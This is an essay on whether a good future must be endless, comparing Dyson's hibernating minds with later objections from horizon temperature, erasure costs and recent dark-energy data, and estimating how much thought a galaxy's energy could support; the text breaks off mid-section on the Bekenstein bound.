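# Must a good future be endless? Finite, vast and infinite futures compared

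## What does it mean for a future to be endless?

An endless future is one with no last moment. Philosophers, economists and physicists have asked whether such a future would be better than a very long one that stops, that is, whether stopping loses something that no finite span could make up for. The physicist Steven Weinberg closed a 1977 book on the early universe with a short chapter about the universe's end, where he wrote that "The more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless." Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, quoted the line to disagree with it. He calculated what life could do in a universe that expands for ever, concluded that life might never have to stop, and described a universe "growing without limit in richness and complexity".

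Dyson's reply mixes physics with a judgement of value, as he admitted, and the two need separate treatment. Which futures are possible depends on energy, temperature and the shape of the universe. That doesn't settle which futures are valuable, since an endless future could be dull and a finite one magnificent. And because nobody knows which future lies ahead, we also need to ask how to choose when an act might slightly raise or lower the chance of a very long future or an endless one.

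### Five measures of a future

A future's length can be measured in at least five ways. Clock time is the number of years that pass. Usable energy is energy that can still do work, unlike heat at the same temperature as everything around it. Computing steps are the elementary operations a brain or machine performs as it thinks. Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it, measured by how much thinking the mind does rather than by the clock. The count of distinct experiences includes only those that differ from every earlier one, so reliving a day exactly adds nothing to it.

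Dyson gave subjective time a formula. Suppose someone could copy a mind into a colder form, and that the copy would think more slowly in proportion to its absolute temperature T. The subjective time it lives up to clock time t is then

u(t) = f ∫₀ᵗ T(t′) dt′

where f is a constant, 1/300 per kelvin per second, which Dyson chose so that a human being at about 300 kelvin lives roughly one "moment of consciousness" each second. A mind at 3 kelvin would live one such moment every hundred seconds. On the same assumption its power use falls with the square of the temperature, to a ten-thousandth, so each moment costs a hundredth as much energy. A cold mind thinks slowly and cheaply. All this rests on a premise that Dyson called purely theoretical and beyond any present experimental test: that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and would survive a change of material.

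The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit at temperature T. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at 300 kelvin, and a hundred times as many at 3 kelvin. Erasure requires energy because it merges two possible states into one, and the lost distinction has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings. The physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, point out that calculation itself has no such minimum. A computer in contact with a heat bath can in principle run reversibly, giving off arbitrarily little heat if it runs slowly enough. But resetting a register always produces heat, and a mind with limited memory must reset registers to take in anything new.

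In a human life the five measures rise together, since more years bring more thoughts. Over cosmic spans they come apart.

The first case is a universe that expands for ever but allows only a finite amount of computation. Krauss and Starkman argue that any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. They add that if a cosmological constant (a fixed energy density of empty space) drives the expansion, a faint and permanent background of radiation sets a lowest temperature, below which nothing can operate without using energy for refrigeration. With a store of energy E and a lowest temperature T, the number of erasures cannot exceed E/(kT ln 2). That number may be enormous, but it is finite, so thought eventually stops while time continues.

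Suppose instead that each step of computation uses half as much energy as the one before. If the first step uses half a unit, then all the steps together use no more than one unit, however many there are. Infinite computation on finite energy is therefore mathematically possible, and Dyson thought it might be physically possible too. He argued that a society as complex as present humanity could think for ever on about the energy the sun radiates in eight hours, if it cooled down and hibernated for longer and longer stretches. Krauss and Starkman accept the mathematics, under certain assumptions about how fast a system can shed heat, but deny that a living mind could think for ever this way, because observing the world and forgetting old memories both dissipate energy.

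They also argue that even if Dyson were right about the energy, a finite supply of information would allow only finitely many of those infinitely many computations to be distinct. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so a machine with ten bits has 1,024. If it runs by fixed rules and receives nothing from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat the same loop. Subjective time can therefore be infinite while the number of distinct experiences is finite. Dyson saw the difficulty, called immortality with a finite memory "highly unsatisfactory", and looked for a form of memory that could keep growing.

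A future could contain infinitely many steps and still last a finite time by the clock. If the first step takes a minute, the next half a minute, the next a quarter, and so on, they all fit into two minutes. Philosophers call such a sequence a supertask. Max Black objected in 1950 that nobody could complete one, because it has no final step. The usual reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016), is that "complete" can mean either performing a last step or performing every step, and a supertask can be completed in the second sense. People form their intuitions on finite tasks, where the two meanings coincide.

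Two proposals describe how a physical universe could fit infinite computation into a finite time. In Frank Tipler's scheme, life in a collapsing universe thinks faster and faster as the end approaches, and so has infinitely many thoughts before it. A review in the London Review of Books said that living "for ever" ought to mean having an infinite sequence of new thoughts, while the philosopher Graham Oppy, in *Colonising the Galaxies*, found "not the slightest reason" to think Tipler's theory true. The other proposal comes from general relativity, in which two people who follow different paths can record different elapsed times. *Non-Turing Computers and Non-Turing Computability*, by Hogarth, describes spacetimes where the difference is infinite. One traveller has endless time by their own clock and can use it to test a conjecture on every even number, one after another. A second person can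 receive a signal from any point on that journey within a fixed, finite wait. If the traveller finds a counterexample, the second person receives a signal by the end of the wait; if no signal has come by then, the conjecture is true. Every such spacetime contains a naked singularity, a region where prediction from earlier conditions breaks down, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether our universe could allow such a computation.

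A being in the two-minute case would have no last thought, even though its world would end. Anyone who says that a good future must be endless therefore has to say which measure they mean.

### Vast futures and infinite ones

Ordinary speech uses "endless" and "infinite" for anything very large. In *What is the upper limit of value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that such words are always hyperbole when they describe what human decisions can achieve. They estimate that the Milky Way has room for at most about 10¹³⁴ bits of storage, and that the largest number that could be written there by counting in binary has about 3 × 10¹³³ decimal digits. They acknowledge that the figure depends on current physics being broadly right, but it shows that a number can be too large to imagine and still be finite. Removing half of a vast but finite future leaves half as much. If every odd-numbered day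 is removed from an endless calendar, the remaining days can still be paired one to one with the original days, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on. The mathematician Richard Dedekind defined an infinite collection as one that can be matched in this way with only a part of itself.

There is an older distinction within the infinite. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Infinite* defines a potential infinity as a process that never ends but is finite at any given time, and an actual infinity as one that exists complete. Counting aloud for ever would be potentially infinite. The points on a one-metre line are actually infinite in number, although the line has two ends. Linnebo and Shapiro (2019), in *Actual and Potential Infinity*, trace the first notion to Aristotle, for whom the infinite meant that "there is always another and another to be taken", each thing taken being finite.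 They restate the view in the logic of possibility and necessity. With days in place of their numbers, it comes to a pair of claims:

- Necessarily, for every day there is, there could be a next day.
- It is impossible for there to be, all at once, a next day for every day.

Leibniz held a similar position. He wrote that calling terms infinite in number means that there are "more than any specific number" of them, not that some particular number is infinite. Georg Cantor, who founded the modern theory of infinite sets, answered that a potential infinity presupposes an actual one, since a quantity that grows without limit needs a definite range to grow through. Most mathematicians now side with Cantor, though Linnebo and Shapiro argue that the older notion of potential infinity is coherent.

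Someone living an endless life is finitely old on every day of it, even day 10¹⁰⁰. If what matters is the infinite total of days, its value belongs to the life as a whole and not to any stage within it. The potential infinite is enough if what matters is never facing a last day, and the size of the total is then irrelevant.

### A scale of years

A few reference points help distinguish finite futures of different lengths. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) put recorded history at 5,000 years, the time the Earth will remain habitable for humans at roughly a billion years, and the time until the last conventional stars form at trillions of years.

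Recent studies have lengthened estimates of how long Earth will stay habitable, at least for plants. The sun brightens as it ages. On the older account, warmer rain weathers rock faster, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants starve about 0.9 billion years from now. In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), Graham and colleagues found that if weathering responds only weakly to temperature, plants instead die of heat after 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026), Haqq-Misra and Wolf used a three-dimensional climate model and estimated up to about 1.8 billion years under either assumption about weathering, provided that some plants can live on far less carbon dioxide than the usual limit allows. By then Earth would be close to losing its oceans.

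Times after the stars die out are easier to write as powers of ten. *A Dying Universe*, by Adams and Laughlin, uses the "cosmological decade", which is the exponent of a time in years written this way. The universe is now in decade 10. Ordinary stars evolve and die out by decade 15, protons may decay between decades 30 and 40, and black holes evaporate between decades 60 and 100. Krauss and Starkman put the ultimate limits on a civilisation's life beyond 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years, depending on cosmology and biology, and warn that the death of stars or the decay of matter may cause trouble much sooner. Even 10⁵⁰ years is 10³⁷ times as long as the ten trillion years of starlight, but it is still finite, and no finite length of time is closer to endless than any other.

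### Adding up value

The simplest rule for comparing futures of such different sizes is the total view, on which an outcome is better the larger the sum of value in it. If ten billion people live at a welfare level of 5, the total is 50 billion. If twenty billion live at level 3, the total is 60 billion, so the larger population is better on the total view, even though its people are less happy. Greaves and MacAskill provisionally adopt this view in arguing that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They call their evaluative assumptions plausible but controversial. They also assume that the value of the whole future is the value of the near future plus the value of the far future.

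A value location is whatever we assign value to before summing, such as a person, a moment or a point in space and time. If a woman lives eighty good years worth 1 each, her life is a single location worth 80 if locations are persons, or eighty locations worth 1 each if they are years. The total is the same either way. With infinitely many locations, the result can depend on how we count them. Suppose good days worth +1 alternate forever with bad days worth −1. If we add them in that order, the running total flips between 1 and 0 and never settles. Because the supply of both is endless, we can also count two good days for each bad one, and then the total grows without limit.

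Choice under uncertainty also requires expected value, which is the average of an act's possible values, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five for certain. Large outcomes can dominate this average even when they are unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill compare a future of 10 billion people per century for a million years with one of a trillion per century for 100 million years. Giving the larger future a 1 per cent chance multiplies the expected number of people by about a hundred. The multiplier grows with the size of the larger future. If that future has infinite value, any probability above zero makes the average infinite, so expected value no longer distinguishes a likely endless future from a very improbable one.

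## Does physics allow thinking to go on for ever?

Dyson designed his scheme for a universe that expands for ever while gravity slows the expansion. He assumed that the laws of physics never change and that protons never decay. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unidentified energy that fills empty space. Whether thought could go on for ever now depends largely on how dark energy behaves in the future.

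### Dyson's hibernating society

On Dyson's scaling law, a mind at temperature T needs a power of

m = kfQT²

where k is Boltzmann's constant, f is the constant in his formula for subjective time, and Q is the creature's complexity, meaning the number of bits of disorder it produces in each moment. A human body gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, which makes Q about 10²³. Dividing the power by the rate of thinking, fT, gives the energy cost of one moment, kQT.

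Suppose the mind cools as the universe ages, with T falling as t^(−p). If p = 1/2, for example, the temperature drops tenfold when the universe's age grows a hundredfold. Total subjective time is then proportional to the integral of t^(−p), and total energy use to the integral of t^(−2p). The integral of t^(−s) out to infinite time is finite if s is more than 1 and infinite otherwise. Any p above 1/2 and up to 1 would therefore seem to allow endless thought on finite energy.

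Waste heat limits how cold a mind can run. In empty space a body can lose heat only by radiating it, and Dyson showed that a body with N electrons at temperature T can radiate no more than a fixed multiple of NT³. Halving the temperature cuts the heat from thinking to a quarter, but it cuts the capacity to radiate to an eighth. Below about (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin, where Q measures the mind's complexity, the mind produces heat faster than it can radiate it. This minimum temperature cannot fall to zero, because a finite supply of matter limits N and a mind needs some minimum complexity. The minimum temperature sets a minimum power, so the mind eventually uses up any finite store of energy.

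Dyson's way round the floor was hibernation. Suppose a society is awake for a fraction g of the time and keeps its radiator running while it sleeps. Its average heat output falls by the factor g while its capacity to radiate stays the same, so the lowest workable temperature falls by the same factor. A society awake one day in a hundred can be a hundred times colder. Dyson let g fall in proportion to T, which puts one more factor of t^(−p) into each integral:

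- Subjective time adds up as the integral of t^(−2p), which is infinite if p is at most 1/2.
- Energy use adds up as the integral of t^(−3p), which is finite if p is above 1/3.

Both conditions hold when p is above 1/3 and at most 1/2.

| p | Subjective time | Total energy used |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | infinite, growing as t^(1/2) | infinite |
| 1/3 | infinite, growing as t^(1/3) | infinite, growing as log t |
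| 3/8 | infinite, growing as t^(1/4) | finite |
| 1/2 | infinite, growing as log t | finite |
| 2/3 | finite | finite |

Dyson chose 3/8 as his example. When the universe is a million times its present age, his society lives at about 1.7 kelvin and is awake roughly one day in 178. Its total subjective time doubles each time the age of the universe grows sixteenfold, and the energy it needs for the rest of the future halves each time the age grows 256-fold. The surroundings must also cool at least as fast as the society does, since a body cannot shed heat into something warmer. Dyson assumed a universe whose expansion is slowing, which meets this condition because the background radiation left over from the Big Bang cools at least as fast as t^(−2/3).

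Dyson proposed an analogue memory, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars recede, an observer can measure the angle to more and more digits, so a fixed number of parts can hold a growing record. The capacity grows only as the logarithm of time, and Dyson admitted that this would severely limit how fast an immortal civilisation could add to its permanent knowledge.

His assumption that protons do not decay is important, though it gets only a brief mention. If they do decay, no atoms will remain from which to build a radiator or a mind, however much energy is available.

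### Energy, horizons and alarm clocks

The first of Krauss and Starkman's several objections to the scheme concerned fuel. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, each observer is surrounded by a horizon about 18 billion light years away, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. Light from every galaxy outside our local supercluster will be stretched by a factor of about 5,000 every 150 billion years. In a little over two trillion years, the wavelength will exceed the width of the horizon. A civilisation will then have only the fuel in its own supercluster.

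They argued that the supply would be finite even without a cosmological constant. A machine that gathers distant matter has to pull it in by gravity, and in most expanding universes the expansion eventually overcomes that pull at large distances. Radiation thins out so fast that even a black hole absorbing it would collect a finite amount, unless it began some ten thousand times as massive as the visible universe. This does not directly undermine Dyson's argument, since he assumed a finite supply from the start, but it rules out powering endless thought with unlimited fuel and limits the matter available for memory, radiators and spare parts.

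The horizon's temperature is a far greater obstacle to endless thinking. Quantum theory predicts that a horizon at distance R fills the space within it with faint radiation at a temperature T = ħc/(2πkR), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c the speed of light and k the Boltzmann constant. For a horizon 18 billion light years away, T is about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Nobody has detected such faint radiation or could expect to, but the prediction rests on the same reasoning as the evaporation of black holes. A cosmological constant holds the horizon at a fixed distance, so the temperature never falls. A civilisation cannot use the radiation as fuel, because there is no colder place to receive the waste heat.

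At that lowest temperature, every moment of consciousness uses at least kQT of energy, so a finite store of energy can support only a finite number of moments. Hibernation spreads them over a longer time without adding any. If there is a true cosmological constant, this objection succeeds, at least for minds that live on stored energy. It doesn't cover any minds that might arise through random fluctuations of the background.

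Krauss and Starkman also thought that hibernation would fail in every expanding universe, because a hibernating society needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy and has some complexity, so the limits that apply to minds apply to it too. It will also break eventually, with nobody awake to mend it. If the clock has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during each sleep, the society has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million sleeps and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving ten million.

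Endless survival is still mathematically possible. If the chances of failure in successive sleeps are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, they sum to 1/2, and the society has at least an even chance of never failing. It would have to keep making its clocks more reliable, for instance by adding spare ones, and Krauss and Starkman reply that a finite number of particles allows only finite reliability. Dyson's own figures support them. He calculated that atoms in cold rock slowly change places by quantum tunnelling, so that over about 10⁶⁵ years any solid object flows like a liquid. A clock would lose its shape unless something kept rebuilding it. The objection is strong against a society of fixed size, although it rests on a general expectation about failure rather than a calculation for any particular design.

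### Reversible computing and the cost of forgetting

A mind might try to get around its limited energy supply by computing reversibly, which requires no minimum amount of energy. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and gives out one. It outputs 0 for three different inputs, so it erases information and gives off heat. A controlled-NOT gate leaves the first bit alone and flips the second only if the first is 1. Each output comes from exactly one input, and applying the gate twice restores the original bits. Charles Bennett and others showed that reversible gates can carry out any computation. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear its workspace.

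The copied answer stays in memory, however, and so does every observation from outside. The machine can run its own steps backwards, but it cannot reverse the arrival of a signal from outside. When the memory is full, it must either use energy to erase something or stop taking anything in. Krauss and Starkman allow that an existence which only reshuffles old data, "even nirvana", might avoid this use of energy, but they decline to call it life. They add that reversible computing needs a heat bath, which an expanding universe eventually removes. Any finite body will encounter only a finite number of background photons in the whole of the future, so eventually no more will reach it.

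The energy needed for erasure depends on temperature. If a mind halves its temperature between one erasure and the next, each erasure takes half as much energy as the last, so infinitely many of them use a finite amount. Erasure therefore ends thought if there is a lowest temperature, but not necessarily if cooling can continue. Krauss and Starkman considered whether a body could keep radiating well enough to cool like this. They reported, without including the calculation in their paper, that even in the most optimistic case the body's density would have to fall as the universe expands. That condition is demanding, but it doesn't prove that such cooling is impossible.

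They preferred an argument from quantum states, which they thought more general. Whenever a system gives off heat, it drops to a state of lower energy. Infinitely many such drops need infinitely many states, crowded ever closer together above the lowest one, and no finite system has them. This argument is convincing for a machine of fixed size but less clearly so for one that grows. The spacing between the energy levels of a particle in a box falls as the square of the box's width, so doubling the width brings the levels four times closer together and opens new low-energy states. The dispute depends on whether a mind could expand with the universe and still hold together.

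### What changes if dark energy weakens

Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, kept Dyson's assumptions and varied the dark energy. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1, and its density never changes. Dark energy with any w below −1/3 accelerates the expansion, but if w is above −1, its density falls as space grows.

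Freese and Kinney found that for every constant w strictly between −1 and −1/3, even −0.99, the horizon recedes and its temperature falls as 1/t. Dyson's society needs its surroundings to cool faster than t^(−1/3), so this is more than fast enough. Freese and Kinney also studied quintessence, a hypothetical field that drives acceleration as it rolls slowly down a slope of potential energy. If the potential varies as the n-th power of the field, with n negative, the temperature falls as t^(−|n|/(4 + |n|)). This is faster than t^(−1/3) when n is below −2. At n = −4, for instance, the temperature falls as t^(−1/2).

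Freese and Kinney's answer to the argument from quantum states uses the same receding horizon. No quantum wave can be longer than the horizon is wide, so the horizon sets the lowest available energy. As the horizon grows, this energy falls and new states keep appearing, so the system reaches its ground state only after infinite subjective time. Freese and Kinney call this argument speculative and doubt whether such a system still counts as finite. Still, their reply shows that Krauss and Starkman's general argument needs the extra premise that the set of available states stays fixed.

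They concede that a civilisation can never enlarge its digital memory while the expansion accelerates, because matter beyond the horizon is out of reach. They conclude that life might be immortal although "any individual is doomed to mortality". Quantum computers wouldn't change this. On Freese and Kinney's optimistic estimate, such machines would enormously reduce the energy needed, but only by a fixed factor, which cannot turn an infinite total into a finite one or the reverse.

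### Collapse, supertasks and new universes

Frank Tipler's scheme depends on a collapsing universe, a case Dyson had already considered and rejected. If τ is the time left before the end, the background temperature rises as τ^(−2/3). A mind that stays as hot as its surroundings lives a finite subjective time and uses infinite energy. If its temperature instead rises as 1/τ or faster, its subjective time is infinite, but it still needs infinite energy. Tipler hoped to get this energy from the collapse itself. If space shrinks faster in some directions than in others, radiation becomes hotter in those directions, and life could run an engine on the temperature difference, which grows without limit.

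Tipler's plan needs a universe that collapses in a particular way, and a civilisation that has spread throughout it and can steer the collapse. Only finitely many thoughts fit in before the universe reaches the Planck temperature, about 10³² kelvin, so the infinitely many others would have to happen above it, where no established theory describes matter.

Computational supertasks meet a similar obstacle. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any change of state, roughly ħ divided by the energy involved, so a computer that halves the time of each step must keep doubling its energy. If the first step takes a minute, a step after about 150 halvings would be shorter than the Planck time, 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, below which present physics gives no account of duration. Hogarth's spacetimes avoid this speeding up because the traveller computes at an ordinary pace forever. But the traveller then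 needs enough energy for infinitely many steps, or some way to make each step use ever less energy, which is Dyson's problem again.

A civilisation might instead escape to a new universe. Krauss and Starkman, who otherwise conclude that life must end, mention that someone might one day create "baby universes" through wormholes, black holes or collisions of magnetic monopoles, which are hypothetical particles. They call these ideas vastly more speculative than the rest of their paper. Freese and Kinney point to a proposal by Alan Guth and Edward Farhi for making a universe in a laboratory, which its makers could then move into. Nobody has shown how to make such a universe, or how a person or a record could enter it. If a civilisation could start a new universe but send nothing else into it, the result would be an endless family of civilisations, each with a finite life and no memory of the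 one before.

### The evidence on dark energy in late 2026

Cosmologists reconstruct the expansion from three main kinds of data. Type Ia supernovae are exploding white dwarf stars of nearly standard brightness, so their faintness gives their distance. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and cosmologists use that spacing to measure distances. They use the cosmic microwave background, light left over from the Big Bang, to determine the conditions in the early universe. Researchers usually fit the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

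In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, published its first three years of measurements. Combined with data on the microwave background, the measurements differed from the predictions of a cosmological constant by 3.1 sigma. Chance alone would produce a deviation of at least three sigma about once in 370 trials, and physicists usually require five sigma before they announce a discovery. Adding supernova data gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three supernova catalogues was used.

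Later recalibrations brought the catalogues closer together (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues 2026, *Supernovae Unite*). A new analysis of the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae lowered the highest figure from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. Revised masses for the galaxies in which the supernovae exploded moved Union3 from 3.8 to 3.4 and Pantheon+ from 2.8 to 3.2. Camilleri and colleagues then merged Pantheon+ and the Dark Energy Survey sample into one consistently treated catalogue of 2,884 supernovae. With the other data included, they found w₀ of about −0.86 and wₐ of about −0.60, a departure of 3.3 sigma. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra adjustable numbers, gave only weak support for changing dark energy.

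Tamara Davis, a member of the team, said in the University of Queensland's *Big supernova dataset challenges dark energy theory* (2026) that two completely independent measurements now hint at variation in dark energy, and that the new catalogue departs from the standard model "in a slightly different direction" from the 2024 supernova results. The strength of the signal still comes from combining the data sets. *Evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI DR2 BAO* (Chaudhary, Capozziello and colleagues, 2025) found a signal of only 1.1 to 2.3 sigma in late-time data alone, and traced much of the signal within DESI's own measurements to two samples of galaxies.

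The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is the best-known sceptic. He and others compared supernovae that appear in two catalogues and found a mismatch between the brightnesses of nearby and distant ones. The Dark Energy Survey team replied that the comparison ignored a necessary correction for faint supernovae that telescopes miss, and that better modelling explains most of the remaining mismatch. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that neither side has changed its mind. Efstathiou noted the claimed 1-in-50,000 chance of a fluke and said, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong", while Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, said she was "very convinced" by the result.

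Most of the early evidence for changing dark energy did come from nearby supernovae. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, reports that when his group left 194 of them out of an analysis of DESI's first-year data, models with changing dark energy lost almost all their advantage. But errors in supernova distances cannot explain the 3.1 sigma preference for changing dark energy that DESI's three-year data show without any supernovae. That figure also depends on the microwave background, and part of it could come from error in one poorly measured quantity, the amount of this background light that electrons scattered after the first stars formed. The evidence for changing dark energy is worth taking seriously, but it is too weak to settle how the universe ends.

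### Three fates for thought

In *Principle of no paradoxical Universe*, Ngo (2026) sets out three things that weakening dark energy could do next. It could regain its strength, fade towards zero while staying positive, or become negative. Present data give little indication of which will happen. If we extend the fitted formula into the future using Camilleri and colleagues' numbers, w would rise past −1/3 when the universe is about 1.9 times its present size, and dark energy would then stop driving acceleration. But cosmologists chose that formula as a convenient summary of the past, and no observation tests it beyond the universe's present size.

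If dark energy recovers and settles at a positive constant, the horizon temperature settles too. Time goes on and thought doesn't.

If dark energy fades to zero, matter comes to dominate again, the horizon recedes without limit and its temperature falls as 1/t. This reopens Dyson's question, though failing clocks, limited memory and the possible decay of protons remain problems. Krauss and Starkman considered this case, a flat universe dominated by matter, and saw two outcomes. Either structures stop forming and life is confined to isolated regions with finite energy, or ever larger structures collapse and carry life into a black hole.

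No measurement could confirm that dark energy fades all the way to zero. A positive constant a billion times weaker than today's dark energy would be undetectable now, yet it would eventually dominate because matter keeps thinning out while the constant stays the same. The lowest temperature the universe could reach varies as the square root of the constant, so a constant a billion times weaker would lower that temperature by a factor of only about 32,000, and thought would last much longer but still end.

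A negative constant, however small, also dominates eventually, but it makes the universe collapse. As matter thins out, the negative energy cancels what is left, and the expansion stops and reverses. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, estimate when this might happen. In their model, dark energy is the sum of a cosmological constant and an axion field, a very light hypothetical field that has only recently begun to roll towards its minimum. Their best fit has a strongly negative constant, which the field's positive energy outweighs for now. In that case, the universe grows to 1.69 times its present size about 11 billion years from now, then shrinks, and ends 33.3 billion years after the Big Bang, roughly 20 billion years from today. That future would be about 10⁴⁰ times shorter than the 10⁵⁰ years that energy supplies might allow.

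The predicted date of collapse depends on how the model is fitted to the data. When Luu and colleagues used the average of the values that fit the data instead of the single best fit, the lifespan rose to 40.3 billion years, and a cosmological constant of exactly zero, which would mean no collapse, remained consistent with the data. They also fitted negative and positive constants separately, because their search program got stuck on the positive solution when they allowed both. The negative case fitted better, but the 33-billion-year lifespan applies only to that case. Ngo obtained a similar lifetime, about 35 billion years, from a model with a different field, but this is weak support because the potential in that model falls without limit, which makes collapse inevitable.

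In *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely the universe is to collapse, but not when it would. They modelled dark energy as a field whose potential has a central peak and a valley on either side, like that of the Higgs field. If the valley floor lies below zero, the universe eventually collapses. They assigned prior probabilities to the height of the peak, its curvature and the position of the valleys, updated them with the data, and found a 93.8 per cent posterior probability that the floor is negative.

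That probability assumes the model is correct, and the model has some awkward features. The best fit lies in the remaining 6.2 per cent, where the floor is positive and the universe never collapses. Its curvature is almost at the edge of the range that Gialamas and colleagues allowed, which suggests that a wider range would have changed the result. The field must also start within about 10⁻⁴⁶ Planck masses of the peak, and Gialamas says nobody has explained why. The simple formula for w, which implies nothing about a valley floor, does better than the Higgs-like field on a standard score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Both the 33 billion years and the 93.8 per cent also rely on Dark Energy Survey supernova data from before the recalibration that cut the signal from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma.

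## How much thought and experience can a finite future hold?

If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the cosmic horizon keeps space at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin for ever, so any finite store of energy can erase only a finite number of bits. That number determines how much thought such a future can hold, and it is easy to calculate for a single galaxy.

### A budget for one galaxy

Sandberg and Manheim estimate the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings at about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms. Suppose a civilisation could turn all of that mass into usable energy and devote the energy entirely to erasing bits at the horizon temperature.

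- The energy is mc², which comes to about 2.7 × 10⁵⁹ joules.
- Erasing one bit takes kT ln 2, which at 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵³ joules.
- Dividing the energy by the cost gives about 1.4 × 10¹¹² erasures.

At the present background temperature of 2.7 kelvin, the same energy would allow only about 10⁸² erasures, so the colder future would allow roughly 10³⁰ times as many.

The calculation uses the horizon temperature as T in Landauer's formula. Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, makes the same substitution but treats the horizon temperature as an effective temperature for the surroundings, and does not claim that the horizon itself is the heat bath.

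The result is an upper bound, and no real civilisation would come near it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star like the sun radiates away only about 0.07 per cent of its mass in its lifetime, so turning all of its mass into energy would take a more drastic method, such as feeding matter to tiny black holes that then evaporate. Only about 6.5 per cent of the galaxy's mass is ordinary matter, which alone would give about 9 × 10¹¹⁰ erasures, and nobody knows whether dark matter could serve as fuel. A civilisation would also have to leave some matter unburned to build its computers.

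The bound also doesn't account for the decay of matter or the energy needed to correct errors. Even a reversible computer occasionally makes errors, and it has to erase bits to correct them. Running slowly reduces the heat from friction within the machine, but it leaves more time for errors to accumulate during each step, so past some point slowing down wastes more energy than it saves.

### From erasures to years of thought

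Converting erasures into experience requires an estimate of how much computing a human mind does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, measured this in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10 per cent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the figure of 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and notes that there is no standard answer, because the figure depends on which events in the brain count as operations.

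A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ steps a second one brain-year takes about 3.2 × 10²² steps. If each step erases one bit, the galaxy's budget covers about 4 × 10⁸⁹ brain-years. Ten billion people would need 4 × 10⁷⁹ years to live through that much experience. At 10¹⁷ steps a second the total falls to 4 × 10⁸⁷ brain-years, and at 10²¹ it falls to 4 × 10⁸³.

Copying a brain may take more computing than matching its performance. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second. At the same rate per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That would leave between 10⁸⁷ and 2 × 10⁸⁸ brain-years. All these figures also assume, as Dyson did, that a mind could survive a change of material.

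The assumption of one erasure per step could be too high or too low. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) counts a floating-point operation on 64-bit numbers as 64 operations on single bits. If each of those erased a bit, the total would drop to about 7 × 10⁸⁷ brain-years. A mostly reversible mind would erase far fewer bits than it takes steps, so the same energy would support more thought. The figure of 4 × 10⁸⁹ brain-years is therefore an upper bound only for minds that erase at least one bit per step and need at least 10¹⁵ steps a second.

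Present technology gives a much lower figure. El Capitan, which led the list of the world's fastest supercomputers through 2025, drew 29.7 megawatts while performing 1.81 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations a second, according to Gurses. That is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation. At that efficiency, the galaxy's mass-energy would support about 5 × 10⁴⁷ brain-years, or ten billion people for 5 × 10³⁷ years. The estimates differ by more than forty powers of ten, but even the lowest far exceeds the trillions of years for which stars will keep forming.

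### How much a finite future can remember

Memory is also limited. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that if a civilisation turned all the ordinary matter in the Milky Way into carbon and stored one bit in each atom, it would have about 9.3 × 10⁶⁶ bits. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the capacity of a human cortex at about 10¹⁵ bytes, so the civilisation could store the contents of about 10⁵¹ brains.

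Physics may permit much denser storage. The Bekenstein bound limits the information inside a sphere of radius R that contains energy E to

I = 2πRE/(ħc)

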